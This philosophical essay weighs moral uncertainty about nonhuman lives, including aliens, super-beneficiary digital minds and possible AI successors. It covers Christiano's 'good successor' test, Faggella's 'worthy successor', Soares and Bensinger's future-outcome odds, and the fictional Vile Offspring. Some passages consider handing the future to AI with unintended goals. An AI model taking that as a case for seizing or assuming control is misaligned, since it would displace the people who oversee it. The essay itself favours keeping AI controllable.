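Suppose we meet an alien species and can't decide between two accounts of what its lives are worth. On the first, an alien life is worth ten human lives. On the second, it is worth a tenth of one. If we think the accounts equally likely, an alien life has an expected worth of

½ × 10 + ½ × 0.1 = 5.05 human lives.

So if we can save either one alien or two humans, we should apparently save the alien. But the conclusion reverses if we change only the unit, from human lives to alien lives. A human life is then worth either a tenth of an alien life or ten alien lives, and the same calculation gives it an expected worth of 5.05 alien lives. Two humans are therefore worth 10.1 aliens, and we should save the humans.

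The name comes from a puzzle in which one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever you pick, swapping seems to either double your money or halve it, for an average gain of 25%, but this can't be true of both envelopes. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, has described the same problem in comparisons between animals and humans.

| | If a human life is worth 1 on both accounts | If an alien life is worth 1 on both accounts |
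|---|---|---|
| First account | Human 1, alien 10 | Human 0.1, alien 1 |
| Second account | Human 1, alien 0.1 | Human 10, alien 1 |
| Average | Human 1, alien 5.05 | Human 5.05, alien 1 |

The two columns differ because they use different units. The middle column fixes the value of a human life, so letting the alien die means a loss of 8 if the first account is true, while letting the two humans die means a loss of only 1.9 if the second is true. The right-hand column fixes the value of an alien life, which makes a human life worth a hundred times as much on the second account as on the first. The losses from the same mistakes are then 0.8 and 19.

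We can avoid choosing a unit by writing h₁ for the worth of a human life on the first account and h₂ for its worth on the second, both on some common scale. It is better to save the alien if 8h₁ is greater than 1.9h₂, or equivalently if h₂ is less than about 4.2 times h₁. So we need to know how much more a human life would be worth if the second account were true, which our original description of the problem doesn't specify.

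One proposed solution is to hold the worth of human lives fixed, because we know from the inside what they are like. This seems right if we are only unsure about facts. Discovering that the aliens live for a thousand years would raise our estimate of what their lives are worth without changing the worth of ours. Holding the worth of alien lives fixed also creates a practical problem, because if there is any chance that an alien life is worth nothing, the expected worth of a human life measured in alien lives is infinite.

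But the aliens know their own lives from the inside. If they are as unsure about us as we are about them, they will hold the value of their own lives fixed and conclude that a human is worth 5.05 aliens, by the same reasoning that leads us to conclude that an alien is worth 5.05 humans. Each species would then have a reason to sacrifice itself for the other. Holding the value of human lives fixed is also doubtful if we are unsure which moral theory is true. The value of a human life, like that of an alien life, may depend on whether only pleasure is valuable or knowledge and freedom are too.

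Another fix is to give each theory equal influence. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended rescaling theories so that the values they assign to our options are equally spread out. If we rescale using only the two options on the rescue ship, the result is a tie whether we could save one human or nine. We can avoid this by including more options, but then we have to decide which ones. Shulman and Bostrom have a related worry that methods giving every agent's preferences equal weight might count a digital thermostat as much as a complex mind.

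We could also multiply the two figures and take the square root. The square root of 10 × 0.1 is 1, so an alien and a human count equally whichever unit we use. But this method gives an alien life no value if there is even a 1% chance that it has none, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

None of these fixes works in every case. When we are unsure about both morality and the facts, we shouldn't put much trust in a figure such as 5.05, and it makes more sense to look for a larger ship.

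### A world with nobody to enjoy it

When we judge a whole world, we also have to consider that it might contain no one who matters morally. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilization full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth, in which no being is conscious or has welfare that matters. He compared it to a Disneyland without children. Competition might gradually produce such a world. Minds made of specialized modules could replace minds that think and feel as wholes if the modular minds did more work, even if nobody wanted this.

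This is possible only if a civilization can achieve a great deal without experiencing anything. Soares thinks it can, and illustrates this with a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe whenever the result isn't full of paperclips. From outside, it would look like a brilliant planner that overcame every obstacle, but it does no thinking. The example shows that steering the world towards a goal doesn't logically require a mind. It is weaker evidence about real civilizations, which can't reset the universe and have to work things out.

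Soares and Bensinger sort futures into seven kinds, according to how good they would be. They then estimate how likely each kind is in several scenarios. In one, humans never build superhuman AI or greatly increase their own intelligence, and no aliens interfere. The odds they give for this scenario work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | What it means | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | The future has at least 95% of the value it could have had | 14% |
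| Weak utopia | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling space with glorious, merely human civilizations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Worse again, but at least as good as filling space with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of experience in it | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | The same, but with little or no experience | 7% |
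| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% |

They warn that all their numbers are off the cuff and that they might revise them after a few more minutes' thought. The categories also let each reader decide what is valuable, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only great art matters could predict exactly the same future and put it in different categories.

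They are even less sure about aliens. They put the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious, rather than few, at one to two or one to three. Those odds assume that their picture of consciousness contains no huge mistake, and they think there is about a one in four chance that it does. They divide aliens into those that would turn galaxies into something worthless and "brethren" that would turn them into something wonderful, if very strange to us. They guess that unconscious brethren are the most common kind of alien, followed by unconscious aliens of the worthless kind. They expect both the best and the worst alien worlds to come from conscious species, because those species are more likely to care about experiences and so to create many of them.

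Soares and Bensinger suggest that a species of unfeeling crystals might have an amazing history and a wild culture, and be fascinating to talk to. They think that on reflection we might prefer a universe with such creatures to one without them. But a fascinating conversation is good for the human who takes part in it. To judge whether the crystals' world is valuable without us, we should imagine a galaxy of them that no conscious being ever visits. That galaxy, which is Bostrom's empty Disneyland, seems much less wonderful.

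The crystals might still have some value. If agents without experience have moral standing, the crystals could matter for their own sake. Or their culture could be like the Vermeer in an otherwise empty universe, which some people think is better than nothing. But I doubt many people would give up a galaxy of happy beings for a galaxy of unseen Vermeers.

### Should we want nonhuman successors?

Soares and Bensinger expect that a random alien species would create a much less valuable future than humans would, and that a superhuman AI with goals we didn't intend would create a much less valuable one than the aliens. Evolution shaped both us and the aliens, so they think the aliens' values are more likely than the AI's to overlap with ours. For example, the aliens might care about their children.

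*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out the rival Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, which holds that humanity's future civilization would produce about as much value per unit of resources as other space-faring civilizations would. This could be true because only a few kinds of species ever manage to settle space, so those that do are alike. We may also know so little about the distant future that learning who started a civilization should hardly change our estimate of its value. This second reason could hold even if the civilizations differed enormously.

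The comparison also depends on which human future we use. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that humanity could survive and still fall far short of the best possible future. If humans would achieve only 20% of the possible value, a species that achieved 25% would do better than us, even though it would also fall far short of our ideals.

The stereotype of the paperclip maximizer may have made people too pessimistic about artificial successors. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people in the effective altruism movement expect AI with unintended goals to create almost nothing of value because they picture this stereotype. The evidence includes a Twitter poll, which is weak support. A critic commenting on the post concedes that none of the considerations he listed makes a clear and strong case that such AI would be less valuable. If the stereotype is unrepresentative,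 we have reason to be less sure that the future would be worthless, but that doesn't show it would be good.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when we should be happy to hand the universe to an AI that doesn't share our aims. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* explains that he separated two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI is a moral patient that can suffer, and whether its preferences would lead to things we value. A machine could suffer terribly and still want to fill the galaxy with things we consider worthless. We would then have a duty not to mistreat it, but also an excellent reason not to put it in charge. Christiano worried that sympathy for the machine could lead people to overlook this, especially if companies designed it to seem sympathetic.

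He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an AI that does what we want and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an AI that does what we want is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. This test is demanding, because an AI that achieved half the value we could have achieved would fail it, even though that would be far better than extinction.

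Christiano thought that some AIs would pass. In his main example, we simulate evolution until it produces a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then hand its members the real world if they would be willing to do the same for others. He admitted that this is an implausible way to build anything, but it is a useful test of our attitudes, because people who reject even these successors probably object to more than strange values. He also appealed to the golden rule, since we would want aliens in our position to consider letting us inherit their world.

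Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in 2025, defends successors more enthusiastically. He calls a being a "worthy successor" if we would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He thinks it should be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and kinds of experience. Requiring consciousness rules out Bostrom's empty Disneyland, but requiring new kinds of experience doesn't guarantee anything good, because they include new kinds of agony.

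Even Christiano preferred to build AI that does what we want, because we could still choose a successor later but couldn't take the universe back from one we had chosen badly. That seems a strong reason to wait, as long as waiting doesn't greatly increase the risk of losing everything.

### Replacing people and sharing with them

Suppose we found a successor that was certainly conscious and happy. Would a world with only its kind be better than a world that also had humans?

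A hypothetical world has 100 happy humans, each with a welfare of 1. In a second world, ten super-beneficiaries, each with a welfare of 100, exist in place of one of the humans and use the resources that human would have used. Total and average welfare are both higher in the second world. If every such swap makes the world better, the best world in the series has a thousand super-beneficiaries and no humans.

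Giving extra weight to people who are worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism, doesn't avoid this result. Suppose we take the square root of each individual's welfare before adding, so that each extra unit counts for less. The human then contributes 1 to the total and the ten super-beneficiaries contribute 10 each, so the swap still looks like a large improvement.

We could say instead that a world is better only if it is better for someone. The super-beneficiaries wouldn't otherwise have existed, so the swap doesn't make anyone better off. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". But they point out that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, since almost none of those people exist yet. The view also doesn't help once the super-beneficiaries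 have arrived, because they are then existing people with needs.

A newer proposal, group prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off *groups*. Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. If they receive y per cent of everything and humans receive x per cent, one version of the view measures the goodness of the world by

√(1000y) + √x.

Suppose super-beneficiaries turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently as humans. If we value a world by adding the square roots of each group's total well-being, the best world gives humans about 0.1% of the resources rather than none. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, the ideal human share falls to about 0.01%. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, each group should get half.

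It is hard to decide what counts as a group. If we use logarithms and count the super-beneficiaries as ten species instead of one, the human share falls from a half to an eleventh, although nobody's life has changed. It is also unclear why a group should have a claim beyond the claims of its members. The view describes well many people's wish for humanity to have a place in the future, but it does little to justify that wish.

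Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian who cares only about total welfare would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because a ten-thousandth of an advanced civilization's wealth would still be vastly more than we have now. Both sides therefore lose little by agreeing, and both avoid the risk of losing almost everything. They can also agree without first settling how many humans an alien is worth.

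The harder part is getting digital minds to keep the agreement once they outnumber and outthink us. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating minds that want to uphold it, but they worry whether it is fair to design a mind's preferences so that it consents. They compare the arrangement to how we look after expensive minorities, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

### The Vile Offspring's solar system

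*Accelerando* doesn't settle whether the Vile Offspring are conscious, so we have to judge their solar system under different assumptions.

Suppose first that the Vile Offspring are conscious and flourishing. They are then super-beneficiaries on almost any theory of welfare, and their civilization may contain more happiness in an afternoon than humans have had in their entire history. Judged only by total welfare, the solar system has improved enormously. Someone who finds this conclusion repellent may be reacting to what the Vile Offspring did to get there, which is a separate matter, or to the word "Vile" in their name.

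Suppose the Vile Offspring are conscious in ways we can't rate. We might think their experiences are as likely to be bad as good, and that either way they matter a million times as much as everything on Earth. The expected value of their world is then zero. But if we raise the chance that their lives are good from 50% to 51%, the expected value rises to 20,000 Earths, and if we lower the chance to 49%, it falls to minus 20,000. We have no evidence that could justify a change of one percentage point, so we shouldn't let the calculation decide anything. All we can say is that the Vile Offspring are irreversibly replacing a world whose value we partly understand with one whose value we don't.

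If the Vile Offspring aren't conscious, their civilization resembles Bostrom's empty Disneyland, except that the dead humans they simulate seem to have feelings. If the Vile Offspring are exploring every possible human experience, as the narrator claims, these people go through every possible torture as well as every possible joy. A solar system where they are the only conscious inhabitants could easily be worse than an empty one. Their suffering would also count against the Vile Offspring on the first two assumptions, though if the Vile Offspring are flourishing, their own happiness might outweigh it in the total.

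The harm to the humans they displace is the same in all three cases. Those humans will probably lose their planet, and almost all of them die if we accept Stross's 2025 account of the book. The happiness of whoever moves in doesn't compensate a woman who loses her home and her children to a construction project.

On the first assumption, her loss would barely change a utilitarian's total. Anyone who thinks that people have rights would reject this calculation, because the Vile Offspring's gains don't entitle them to take what she needs to live. If no moral agent among them chose to dismantle the planets, her death is more like a death in an earthquake than a murder, but she still loses just as much.

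The Vile Offspring could also have spared her by leaving Earth alone, with a gap in the swarm for sunlight, and kept nearly everything they wanted. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and contains about 0.2% of the mass of the planets. A strict utilitarian might still object to sparing it, since even that small fraction could support more happiness than all of humanity. But the same civilization could have grown up around a star with no inhabited planets and been just as happy without starving anyone.
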